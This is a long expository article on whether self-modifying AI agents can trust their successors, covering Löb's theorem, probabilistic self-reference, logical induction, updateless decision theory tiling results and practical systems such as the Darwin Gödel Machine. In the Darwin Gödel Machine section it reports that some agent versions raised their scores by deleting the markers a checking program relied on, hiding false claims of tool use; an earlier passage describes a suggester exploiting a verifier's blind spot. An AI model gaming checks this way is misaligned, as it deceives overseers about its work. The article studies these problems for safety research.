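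The draft shows that comparing actions with a fallback also has a weakness. An agent built to save humanity from an asteroid might have "do nothing" as its fallback. If the first improvement it finds would save 1,000 people and then shut the agent down, the agent chooses it because it is better than doing nothing. Billions then die whom the agent might have saved by searching longer. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still wrote that the results on Vingean reflection covered only limited decision procedures, such as those that aim for an acceptable threshold.

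### Proofs about a fixed model

Logic can still prove a great deal about probabilities, as long as the model stays the same. In probabilistic model checking, an established method, an engineer writes down a system's possible states and the probability of moving from each state to each of the others, and a program calculates the exact probability of reaching a bad state. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* suggests that agents could use existing tools of this kind, such as the modelling language PRISM and the model checker Storm, on models they have written themselves.

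One of its examples is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not collide with anything. For a simple model of this, suppose the robot has to get through a corridor, and each attempt has one of three results:

| Result of one attempt | Probability |
|---|---|
| The robot delivers the package | 79.9% |
| The robot waits and tries again | 20% |
| The robot collides with something | 0.1% |

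Let *x* be the probability that the robot ever collides. It can collide on the first attempt, with probability 0.001, or wait, with probability 0.2, which puts it back where it started. So *x* = 0.001 + 0.2*x*, which gives *x* = 0.00125, or 1 in 800. A model checker sets up an equation like this for every state and solves them together. The result is a theorem about the model, as certain as 2 + 6 = 8.

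An alternative is to prove an upper limit with a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. (In a martingale, such as Steinhardt's risk score, the two are equal.) Give the robot a score of 1 if it has collided, 0 if it has delivered the package, and 0.002 while it is in the corridor. From the corridor, the expected next score is

0.001 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.002 + 0.799 × 0 = 0.0014,

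which is below 0.002. The score therefore never rises on average. If the chance of a collision were more than 0.2%, the average final score would have to be above 0.002, so the chance is at most 0.2%. This is looser than the exact answer, but the checker only has to test an inequality. In a model with infinitely many states, algebra can often test the inequality for all of them at once.

The suggester and verifier work well together here because a valid certificate limits the risk in the model however the suggester found it. So it doesn't matter who chose the number 0.002. In some methods, a neural network proposes the scores. But the 2026 proposal warns that methods which build verification into training still make strong assumptions. They may need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, or exact knowledge of how the system changes over time, and some don't scale to large problems.

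Now suppose the robot learns that a forklift truck is working in the corridor. Each attempt now has a 5% chance of a collision, a 75% chance of a delivery and a 20% chance of a wait, so the probability of ever colliding is 0.05/0.8 = 6.25%. The theorem about 1 in 800 is still true of the old model, but it is a bad guide to what the robot should do.

A careful engineer would have put the forklift into the model from the start. If it is in the corridor on 1% of trips, and the robot can't tell when, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.125% + 0.01 × 6.25%, or about 0.19%. The model then has two theorems:

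- On a trip about which nothing more is known, the risk of a collision is 0.19%.
- On a trip with a forklift in the corridor, the risk of a collision is 6.25%.

Seeing the forklift refutes neither theorem. The logic is still monotonic, so a proof about a probability remains valid when new information arrives. But the new information changes which theorem the robot should act on. If the robot may enter the corridor only when the risk is below 1%, it should go in if it hasn't seen the forklift and stay out if it has.

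A suggester can exploit this as it did with the coin. If it can see the forklift and the verifier can't, it can propose the corridor only when the forklift is there. Each time, it can attach a valid proof that the risk is 0.19%, but the robot will collide on one trip in 16. To prevent this, the parent could require the risk to be below 1% given *every* observation available to the suggester. The proposal would then fail whenever the forklift was present, and the parent could prove in advance that it would.

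Such requirements don't help if the model leaves out the forklift altogether. The 2026 proposal describes a robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has seldom visited. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is fast and safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier would approve the shortcut unless it also had a measure of how little the robot knows about that route. A planner that looks for the most promising route is likely to pick places where its model is too optimistic, so ignorance can have much the same effect as a hostile suggester.

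One approach that the proposal is meant to extend is safe policy improvement. The agent keeps a set of models that fit its data, and changes its behaviour only if it can show that the change is an improvement in all of them. Suppose the data leave the chance of a collision at each attempt somewhere between 0.1% and 0.4%, with the chance of waiting still at 20%. The total risk is then at most 0.004/0.8 = 0.5%, which is below the robot's limit of 1%. This conclusion holds in every model in the set, so it still holds if further data rule out some of the models, or even show which one is right. This recovers some of the monotonicity that probabilities lack, but the conclusion may still fail if the robot learns that a forklift is in the corridor today.

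Existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and don't scale to general problems. They also rely on the set containing a model close enough to the truth. If all the data come from a warehouse without forklifts, every model in the set may be wrong in the same way, and a proof that covers all of them will be wrong too.

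## Can a probabilistic agent trust its own later judgement?

A parent that relies on proofs needs the premise that whatever its successor proves is true. In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff guessed at what a parent that relies on probabilities would need instead. Given that the successor assigns a statement φ the probability *p*, the parent should assign φ the probability *p* too. If *P* stands for the parent's probabilities and *Q* for the successor's, the trust condition is

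*P*(φ | *Q*(φ) = *p*) = *p*.

This would let the parent in the register task finish its argument. Suppose the successor works out a pair of numbers, and φ is the statement "the pair the successor worked out is correct". The successor writes the pair only if it is at least 99% sure of φ. By the trust condition, the parent should then be at least 99% sure of φ, given that the successor writes a pair. Running the successor is therefore worth at least $9.80 if it writes a pair and $0 if it doesn't. The parent doesn't need to know which pair it is.

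The condition also implies that the parent's current confidence in φ should equal the average confidence it expects its successor to have. Suppose the parent thinks there is a 60% chance that the successor will end up 90% sure of φ, and a 40% chance that it will end up 10% sure. The parent should now be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% sure. If it were 80% sure, it would expect its successor to be too doubtful on average, and would have a reason to rewrite the successor.

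Some successors don't deserve this trust. If you are about to take a drug that will convince you that you can fly, you shouldn't believe now that you will be able to fly. If you know something now but will forget it within a year, you shouldn't adopt next year's doubts about it. The condition is reasonable only for a successor that knows everything the parent knows and reasons at least as well. An agent that modifies itself might hope to show from the way it reasons that its successor will meet this standard, but it must first be able to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction.

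### Probabilities that describe themselves

Tarski proved that arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that probabilities can come much closer to describing themselves. MIRI released a draft of their paper with the post *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

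Christiano and his co-authors consider assignments of probabilities to all the sentences of a language. They call an assignment coherent if it amounts to weighing up the possible models of the language, so that the probability of φ is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. They then add a symbol for the assignment *P* itself, which lets sentences mention their own probabilities, and require *P* to be right about its own values in the following sense. For all fractions *a* and *b*:

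*If a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".*

Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 50%". An agent that meets this requirement can give G only one probability:

- At 40%, the agent would be certain that the probability is between 39% and 41%. It would therefore be certain of G, and the probability would have to be 100%.
- At 60%, it would be certain that the probability is between 59% and 61%. It would therefore be certain that G is false, and the probability would have to be 0%.
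- At 50%, it is certain that the probability is between 49% and 51%, between 49.9% and 50.1%, and so on. None of this settles whether the probability is *below* 50%, so the agent can consistently remain 50% sure of G.

If the agent also had to know that the probability was exactly 50%, it would be certain that G is false, and no probability for G would be consistent. The agent can therefore know its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly.

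To prove that such an assignment exists, Christiano and his co-authors take each coherent assignment *P* and collect all the assignments that describe *P* correctly. They need a *P* that belongs to its own collection. For G alone, you can draw this as a graph, with the probability that *P* gives to G on the horizontal axis and the probability that an assignment describing *P* correctly can give to G on the vertical axis. The graph is at 100% to the left of 50% and at 0% to the right. At exactly 50% every height is possible, so a vertical line joins the two parts. The diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, crosses that line at 50%. If exact knowledge were required, the vertical line would be missing and the graph would jump over the diagonal. The full proof handles all sentences at once, in a space with one dimension for each sentence, using a general version of Kakutani's fixed-point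 theorem.

Some sentences can consistently be assigned more than one probability. For example, "The probability of this sentence is above 50%" can have a probability of 0%, 50% or 100%. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyse such sentences with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. In ordinary logic, Löb's theorem settles the corresponding case by showing that a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable.

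The 2013 result proves that an assignment exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. Demski and colleagues consider the system computationally infeasible. In the discussion *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a reader objected that the draft doesn't show how to define the assignment within the language it describes, and suspected that the proof had brought back the outside viewpoint it was meant to avoid.

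The result has a further limit for a parent considering a successor. An agent that knows it is 90% sure of something still needs a reason to think that such beliefs are true 90% of the time. It also learns nothing about what it will believe tomorrow.

### Where Löb's proof breaks

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. To see why, replace "there is a proof of φ" with "φ has a probability of at least 95%", or some other high figure, and try to repeat the proof. Two of its three facts about provability still hold in a suitable form:

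- **Necessitation:** if the agent can prove φ, it can prove that φ has a probability of at least 99%, or any other figure below 100%.
- **Distribution:** doubts add up. If the agent is 99% sure of φ → χ and 98% sure of φ, it is at least 97% sure of χ.

The proof would need exact introspection, the principle that if φ has a probability of at least 95%, the agent is certain that it is at least 95%. This principle fails for an agent that knows its probabilities only to within a margin. Such an agent can be certain that the probability is at least 94.9%, or 94.99%, but not that it is at least 95%.

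Suppose the agent can prove "if φ has a probability of at least 94%, then φ". As in Löb's proof, choose a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a probability of at least 95%, then φ". The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose ψ has a probability of at least 96%.
2. Allowing a margin of one point, the agent is at least 99% sure that ψ has a probability of at least 95%.
3. It is also at least 95% sure of what ψ states, that if ψ has a probability of at least 95%, then φ.
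4. The doubts add up to at most 6%, so the agent is at least 94% sure of φ.
5. By the original assumption, φ is true.

The agent has now proved "if ψ has a probability of at least 96%, then φ". But to prove ψ, it must show that φ also follows when the probability of ψ is between 95% and 96%. A smaller margin narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Ordinary logic has no such gap, because a proof either exists or doesn't.

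There might still have been some other proof of the theorem, but a counterexample rules this out. Suppose the agent knows that the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 100%. It can prove that 3 × 5 ≠ 12, so it can prove that it is at least 99% sure of this, and therefore at most 1% sure that 3 × 5 = 12. So it can also prove

*If I am at least 95% sure that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12,*

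because the "if" part is false. By a probabilistic Löb's theorem, it would then have to prove that 3 × 5 = 12.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove the corresponding statement about proofs, because doing so would prove its own consistency. The agent avoids this problem because it knows that the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 100%. This requires the agent to have coherent probabilities for mathematical statements, which is hard for any agent with limited time to think.

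Armstrong's observation removes an obstacle to trust but doesn't give the parent a reason to trust its successor. The counterexample concerns a statement that the agent can already refute. On an open question, an agent shouldn't accept "if I am 95% sure of this, it is true", since about one in twenty such beliefs should turn out false. Coherence doesn't guarantee the trust condition that the parent needs, since an agent can have coherent probabilities today and still expect to believe nonsense tomorrow. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong didn't prove a positive result about tiling.

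### Beliefs as market prices

An agent that is unsure what a known program will output can become more certain by thinking longer. If it could show that its later opinions will be better than its present ones, it would have a reason to defer to the later ones. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm and proves something of this kind about it.

The algorithm, a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The statements can be about the outputs of long computations or about the inductor's own probabilities. If nobody has a quick way to predict the distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular digit is a 7. If a program only produces outputs in a certain range, the inductor learns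 this too, often before it could compute them. This would be useful to a parent that has its successor's code.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60%. Traders buy and sell at these prices. The probabilities qualify as logical induction if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. ("Efficient" here means that the strategy runs in polynomial time, so that the number of steps it needs by day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.)

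To construct such a market, the algorithm simulates more and more trading strategies, limits the losses of each, and pools them into one firm. Every day it looks for prices at which this firm has almost nothing to gain. Such prices exist because the strategies must respond gradually to price changes. For example, a good strategy buys a share in "today's price of this share is below 50 cents" at 40 cents and sells it at 60 cents. If the strategy changes gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price near 50 cents. This is a fixed-point argument like the one from 2013, except that a computer can find the prices to the required accuracy.

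The inductor learns to trust its later prices because a trader could otherwise profit from the disagreement. Let A be the statement "on day 1,000, the price of φ will be above 95 cents". Suppose that on day 100 a share in A costs 40 cents, and a share in "φ and A" costs 30 cents. The market is then only 75% confident of φ, given that it will later be more than 95% confident. A trader can buy one share in "φ and A" for 30 cents and sell 0.95 of a share in A for 38 cents, which leaves 8 cents in hand. On day 1,000 there are two possibilities:

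- If A is false, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader keeps the 8 cents.
- If A is true, a share in "φ and A" is now worth as much as a share in φ. The trader can sell it for more than 95 cents, owes 95 cents on the shares in A, and again keeps at least 8 cents.

If such chances kept coming, a trader who took every one would make unlimited profits. In a logical inductor, therefore, an 8-cent opportunity of this kind can arise only finitely many times. The same is true of opportunities of any fixed size, even one cent.

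The self-trust theorem makes this precise. Let *m* be a day later than *n*, and let φ be a statement that the inductor can efficiently write down on day *n*. Then

*E*ₙ(1(φ) × *I*(*P*ₘ(φ) > *p*)) ≳ *p* × *E*ₙ(*I*(*P*ₘ(φ) > *p*)).

Here *E*ₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day *n*, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. *I* is 0 when the later price is *p* or lower, 1 when it exceeds *p* by more than a small margin, and rises steadily in between. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Roughly, if the inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above *p*, it would now give φ a probability of at least *p*.

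This theorem is weaker than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's guess in several ways. It gives a lower bound instead of an exact value, although applying it to the negation of φ also gives an upper bound. It also blurs the threshold, which self-reference makes necessary. Let φ be "on day *m*, the price of φ will be below 50 cents". Given that the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so an exact trust condition would fail. In a logical inductor, the later price will be so close to 50 cents that *I* is almost zero, so the theorem requires almost nothing.

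The theorem also covers only the inductor's own later probabilities, and a parent may want a successor that reasons differently. The parent could still study that program's past forecasts, but would have no general theorem to rely on.

For a builder, the greatest weakness is that the guarantee is asymptotic. It describes what happens in the long run and puts no useful limit on the error on any particular day. You could replace the prices for the first billion days with nonsense and the sequence would still qualify, because mistakes on finitely many days can't give a trader unlimited profits. The register task shows how much a small shortfall can matter. If a successor is 99% sure of its pair and that figure is right, running it earns the parent $9.80 on average. If the right figure is 97%, the parent loses $10.60 on average.

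Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and makes no decisions, even about which question to work on next. A parent has to decide whether to run its successor, so it also needs a rule for turning probabilities into actions.

### Tiling without proofs

Under Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A design tiles if an agent built on it never prefers to change its own later choices. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of Demski's research project, calls this a severe requirement that rules out many otherwise attractive decision theories.

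For example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads, and otherwise nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that acts on its current beliefs refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that expects to refuse would therefore rewrite itself beforehand to pay, if it could, so its design doesn't tile.

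Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by having the agent choose the response it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. A UDT agent pays the $10 without having to rewrite itself. UDT was the natural candidate for a tiling theorem, but Demski still knew of none in 2024, when he wrote the post *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*. In 2025, *Understanding Trust* supplied theorems for two versions of UDT, which it describes as sketches.

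UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. Some of these responses may be self-modifications, such as taking a soldering iron to one's own circuits. For any policy π, Demski and colleagues define an effective policy, eff(π), that looks the same from outside but contains no self-modification. Under eff(π), the agent only pretends to use the soldering iron, then chooses the responses that the new circuits would have forced on it.

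They assume that the world is fair, so that the expected utility of a policy depends only on its effective behaviour. A world that punished programs for being written in a certain programming language would break this assumption. The theorem is that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, and the proof is short:

1. Take any self-modifying policy π.
2. Its effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
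3. Both policies therefore have the same effective behaviour, and by fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. So for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good policy without self-modification.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation fixes every response in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision, which conflicts with the Vingean principle. The fairness assumption also excludes the usual reason for self-modification. An agent might want a faster planning routine because thinking takes time and energy, but in this model it takes neither. "Never strictly prefers" is also a weak guarantee, because an indifferent agent could still modify itself.

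UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, when the observation arrives, which makes it possible for an agent to trust its later judgement. But the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press either a red or a green button on two occasions. It forgets its first press before the second, but always knows which press it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. At the first press, it thinks there is only a 20% chance that it will press green at the second.

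| What the agent does at the first press | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Presses green | 0.2 × $10 = $2 |
| Presses red | 0.8 × $5 = $4 |
| Presses green and rewires itself to press green again | $10 |

This agent strictly prefers to rewire itself, so UDT 1.0 doesn't tile here. Demski and colleagues add a coordination assumption. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses, judged separately, must look at least as good as the agent's response. The button game violates this assumption, because always pressing green is the best policy, but pressing green, judged separately, looks worse than pressing red.

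If fairness and coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did for some observation. By fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. By coordination, the effective version's response to that observation must look at least as good as the self-modification. But that response isn't a self-modification, which contradicts the supposition.

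Demski and colleagues warn that this result relies too heavily on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because they have assumed that it believes its decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

### An agent that reasons about its own rule

Their final theorem makes the agent reason about how it decides. Each self-modification can now change only one response and can't force further modifications. The argument compares forcing a later response with leaving it alone:

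1. Forcing the later response is worth the same as acting identically now and having the later self choose that response freely. (This is a more detailed fairness assumption.)
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a present and a later response.
3. The agent expects that if the later response is the one that belongs to the best combination, it will do at least as well as that combination.
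4. It is certain that its later self, which chooses the best response by its own rule, will choose that same response.
5. So leaving the later self alone is at least as good as forcing its response.

The agent doesn't have to know which response its later self will choose, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle better than the earlier theorems do. But at the third step the agent has to know the exact value of that response, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it almost violates the principle. The fourth step assumes that the difficulty in the button game doesn't arise. The proof also needs expectations about the agent's own expectations, which brings back the problem of self-description. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 system for this, although it can't be computed.

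Some researchers would prefer to combine updateless decision theory (UDT) with logical induction, but the two are hard to combine. UDT judges every action by the agent's initial beliefs, while a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything and only its later ones are reliable.

A variant of the predictor's game illustrates what Demski and colleagues want instead. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the predictor shows you some practice tosses first. If the predictor's payment depends on what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the payment depends on how often you would pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. A UDT agent therefore uses evidence unless it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat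 what it learns by thinking in the same way.

It is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent only thinks. The obvious candidate is the complete list of its current probabilities, but a sentence stating this list is far longer than any sentence the inductor has yet assigned a probability. Demski and colleagues outline an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that may solve this problem, and conjecture that further conditions would lead to a tiling theorem.

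*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption that the agent knows the value of its later choice. If the agent's estimate can fall short by up to ε, the same chain of reasoning shows that no self-modification looks better by more than ε. The errors add up along the chain but don't multiply. The paper then tries to show that, for an agent that learns from experience, the average error falls to zero. This needs a further assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, a weaker standard of success, or a requirement that the agent explore its options. Exploration can be expensive; in the register task, an agent that tries a wrong pair loses $1,000.

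An error that vanishes on average can still be large from time to time. An agent that misjudged its options only on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make 20 mistakes in its first million rounds, so its average error would tend to zero. But if one of those mistakes is a permanent change to its goal, the agent can't recover. Demski and colleagues expect any realistic theorem to restrict self-modification, because an agent never finishes observing the consequences of a permanent change and so can't learn from experience whether it is good.

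In *Coherent Care*, Demski discusses a further drawback of UDT while planning another tiling theorem. Someone has to supply the initial beliefs by which the agent judges its actions, and it is unclear which mathematical truths those beliefs should already include. Demski thinks this drawback is especially serious for the question of whether humans can trust an AI, because humans and the AI may not describe the world in the same concepts.

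### When Löb's theorem still applies

The parent's argument from the register task has the same structure when probabilities replace proofs. The parent knows the rule by which its successor acts, and needs a reason to believe that the judgements behind those actions are good. It still has to find that reason without predicting the judgements. The reply to the reviewer, in the document published by Open Philanthropy, gives this kind of continuity as a reason for using logic, since even an AI that isn't based on logic will have to handle uncertainty with a limited ability to work out what follows from what it knows.

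Löb's theorem itself can also return, because its proof doesn't depend on how an agent arrives at its conclusions. It is enough that the agent uses classical logic and has some status for claims, which we can call "accepted", with these features:

- The agent can reason about which claims it accepts, and can form claims that refer to themselves.
- If it accepts a claim, it also accepts that it accepts the claim.
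- If it accepts "if A, then B" and accepts A, it accepts B.
- It accepts, as general truths about itself, that its acceptance works in the ways just described.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends Löb's theorem to reasoners with bounded resources, so limits on memory and speed don't remove the problem.

An agent that works only with degrees of belief lacks some of these features. If "accepted" means "at least 95% probable", the agent can accept both "if A, then B" and A but be only 90% sure of B. It also can't know exactly which claims are above the threshold.

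But a designer might add a step that rounds the probabilities off. Suppose a program marks a claim "verified" once its probability passes 99.9%, keeps an exact record of these marks, and then treats the marked claims, and everything that follows from them, as facts. If the program can also reason in general terms about its own marks, it has all the features on the list, even though it chooses what to mark statistically. By Löb's theorem, it can't accept that everything it marks as verified is true unless it accepts every claim whatsoever. A successor that reports "99.9% sure" instead of "verified" avoids this problem, though its parent still needs a reason to believe the figure.

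## Do self-modifying systems built so far rely on proofs or on tests?

Most self-modifying systems built so far rely on tests. A few programs accept changes to themselves only with a proof, but these are theorem provers and small interpreters, for which people can define correct behaviour exactly. Systems that rewrite themselves to get better at broader work, such as programming, test each change and measure the result.

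### An operating system that replaces itself

Fallenstein and Kumar turned part of the theory of self-trust into working software in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). They used HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic, to prove statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ", which a parent needs for its soundness premise. A consistent logic can't prove all such statements about itself, so they had to add an assumption.

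Fallenstein and Kumar described the logic inside itself, much as a parent might describe its successor's logic. Kumar and other colleagues had already proved that whatever this inner copy proves is true in every model of its axioms. That helps only if the axioms have a model, so Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach by combining fewer, smaller sets or by taking all the subsets of a smaller set. A set of this size is big enough to hold a model of the inner logic. For a given statement φ, their software then proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside it, so if the inner copy proves φ, φ is true.

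Their main example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. The simplest safeguard is to freeze the part that handles replacements. Each update then needs a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and a comparison of the two texts confirms that the frozen part hasn't changed. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted an update to be able to change that part too, including the proof checker. Under their scheme, the system would install a new version only with a proof of this sentence:

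*For every number t, if there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, then the new version is safe for t updates.*

"Safe for t updates" covers the new version and whatever it goes on to install. Suppose the builders want the file to survive three updates, and assume that there are three inaccessible cardinals:

1. They verify directly that the first version doesn't overwrite the file itself.
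2. The first update comes with a proof of the sentence above.
3. The largest of the three cardinals provides a model of the logic that contains the two smaller ones. The sentence is true in this model, so with t = 2, the new version is safe for two further updates.

The new version can use the same argument about its own replacement, because the number of cardinals and the number of remaining updates go down together. Every version must come with the same kind of proof, which covers all values of t, so no version has to use a weaker logic than its parent, unlike the successors in the chain that started from PA+3.

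To show that the file will survive any number of updates, the builders have to assume that there are t inaccessible cardinals for every number t. The existence of a larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, would justify that assumption. Set theorists often work with such assumptions, but if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they can't prove that even one inaccessible cardinal exists.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the logical part and left the self-replacing system to future work. They mention an existing theorem prover, Milawa, that lets a user replace its entire proof checker after proving that the new one accepts only theorems the old one could have proved. Such a proof only compares the two checkers, so it doesn't need the soundness premise, but this requirement excludes any checker that can prove more. With Fallenstein and Kumar's method, a user could in principle install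 a stronger checker by proving that its theorems are true.

### Changing the rules of a programming language

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, wants to apply the same discipline to changes that a language model proposes. A small trusted checker, called the gate, controls changes to the system. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change together with evidence, and the gate admits the change only if the evidence is valid. The proposer corresponds to the suggester, and the gate to the verifier.

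Her main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. In some experimental languages, which date back to the early 1980s, a program can alter the interpreter that is running it. This makes it very hard to prove anything about programs in these languages, because the meaning of an instruction can change while the program runs. Mitchell Wand showed that in one such language, two pieces of code are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables.

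In the notation Amin uses, the first item in a bracketed list is an operation and the rest are its inputs, so (+ 1 2) evaluates to 3. The list (2 3 4) normally makes no sense, because 2 isn't an operation. One proposed change makes the interpreter multiply the items in a list that starts with a number, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The change doesn't affect (+ 1 2), which still evaluates to 3.

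The gate requires the new interpreter to be a conservative extension of the original, meaning that everything that had a value before keeps it. The proposer supplies a proof of this in Lean, a widely used language for writing and checking proofs, and the gate accepts the change. Another proposal would double every numerical result, so (+ 1 2) would become 6. No valid proof exists for this change, and the gate rejects it before it can affect the running system.

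This rule protects old results but doesn't restrict new ones. A change that made (2 3 4) evaluate to 9, by adding the numbers instead of multiplying them, would be just as conservative. The rule would also prevent some repairs. If the original interpreter wrongly evaluated (+ 1 2) to 4, correcting it would change an existing result. A designer can give the gate a different rule, but must then state exactly what that rule should protect.

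A program can also change the rule itself, but only through the gate one level up. Each interpreter runs on another interpreter at that higher level, which stores the rule. Amin lists the logic of this repeated self-approval among the open questions. She also asks which combinations of system and gate are impossible in principle.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine needed a proof that each change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. For example, a seemingly useful tool for running tests may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how the language model inside each agent was trained.

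The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that have high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, suggests a new feature, and edits a copy of its code to add it.
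3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, to make sure it can still edit code. If it can, it goes on to a larger set, and the most promising agents attempt up to 200 tasks.
4. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to real Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise file editing and a routine that tries a task several times and has a language model choose the best attempt.

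Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment with parts of the design removed. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off. When the program kept only the latest agent, one bad change made later progress harder. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

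The gains also carried over to a different language model and a different benchmark. With a newer model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. An agent that had developed on SWE-bench alone scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score.

The DGM could not modify its language model's weights or the procedure that maintained the archive and chose parents. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept them from affecting the rest of the computer, and each run had a time limit.

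These limits matter because a benchmark can't give nearly as much confidence as a proof. Even if an agent solved all 200 tasks, a builder could be 95% confident only that its failure rate on similar tasks was below about 1.5%. That is more than a billion times the rate Fallenstein thought an agent could tolerate over a long series of rewrites. Weak evidence is enough for the DGM because a bad version in the sandbox wastes little more than computing time.

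An agent can also raise its score without doing what the test is supposed to measure. In a side experiment, the researchers used the DGM to discourage agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. According to Sakana AI, some versions scored better by removing the markers that the checking program relied on, so their false claims went undetected.

The tests can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that all its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, which AI models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests don't explain the DGM's gains, because the first agent faced the same benchmark. But a system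 that keeps whatever passes the tests may favour changes that fit the tests' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, the harm could grow from one version to the next.

Later systems still relied on measured performance but made more of the process adjustable. *Hyperagents* (2026) builds on the DGM's archive but lets an agent edit the procedure it uses to produce further changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all the agents descended from it. This restores some of the original Gödel machine's focus on long-term effects, since a change can be valuable for the later changes it makes possible, but the evidence is still measured performance.

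Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that progress always depended on how well a system's work was checked. They rank formal verifiers as the strongest check and a system's opinion of its own work as the weakest. The more convincing examples of self-improvement tend to use the stronger checks. In nearly all the papers, the system improves against a fixed outside standard, and people audit the results. The survey doesn't cover AI companies' unpublished work.

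### Proofs written by machines

In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noted that proofs about large systems needed human guidance. This was still true in 2025, when Ye, Yan and colleagues gave language models 189 small programming tasks in Lean (*VERINA*). One task is to remove the item at position k from a list. Its specification requires the new list to be one item shorter, with the items before position k unmoved and the later ones moved up by one.

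OpenAI's o3, the best general model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and satisfactory specifications for 52.3%. But with one attempt per task, it proved only 4.9% of the programs correct. The best model designed for theorem proving reached 11.2%. Up to 64 rounds of correction using feedback from Lean raised the highest success rate to 20.1%.

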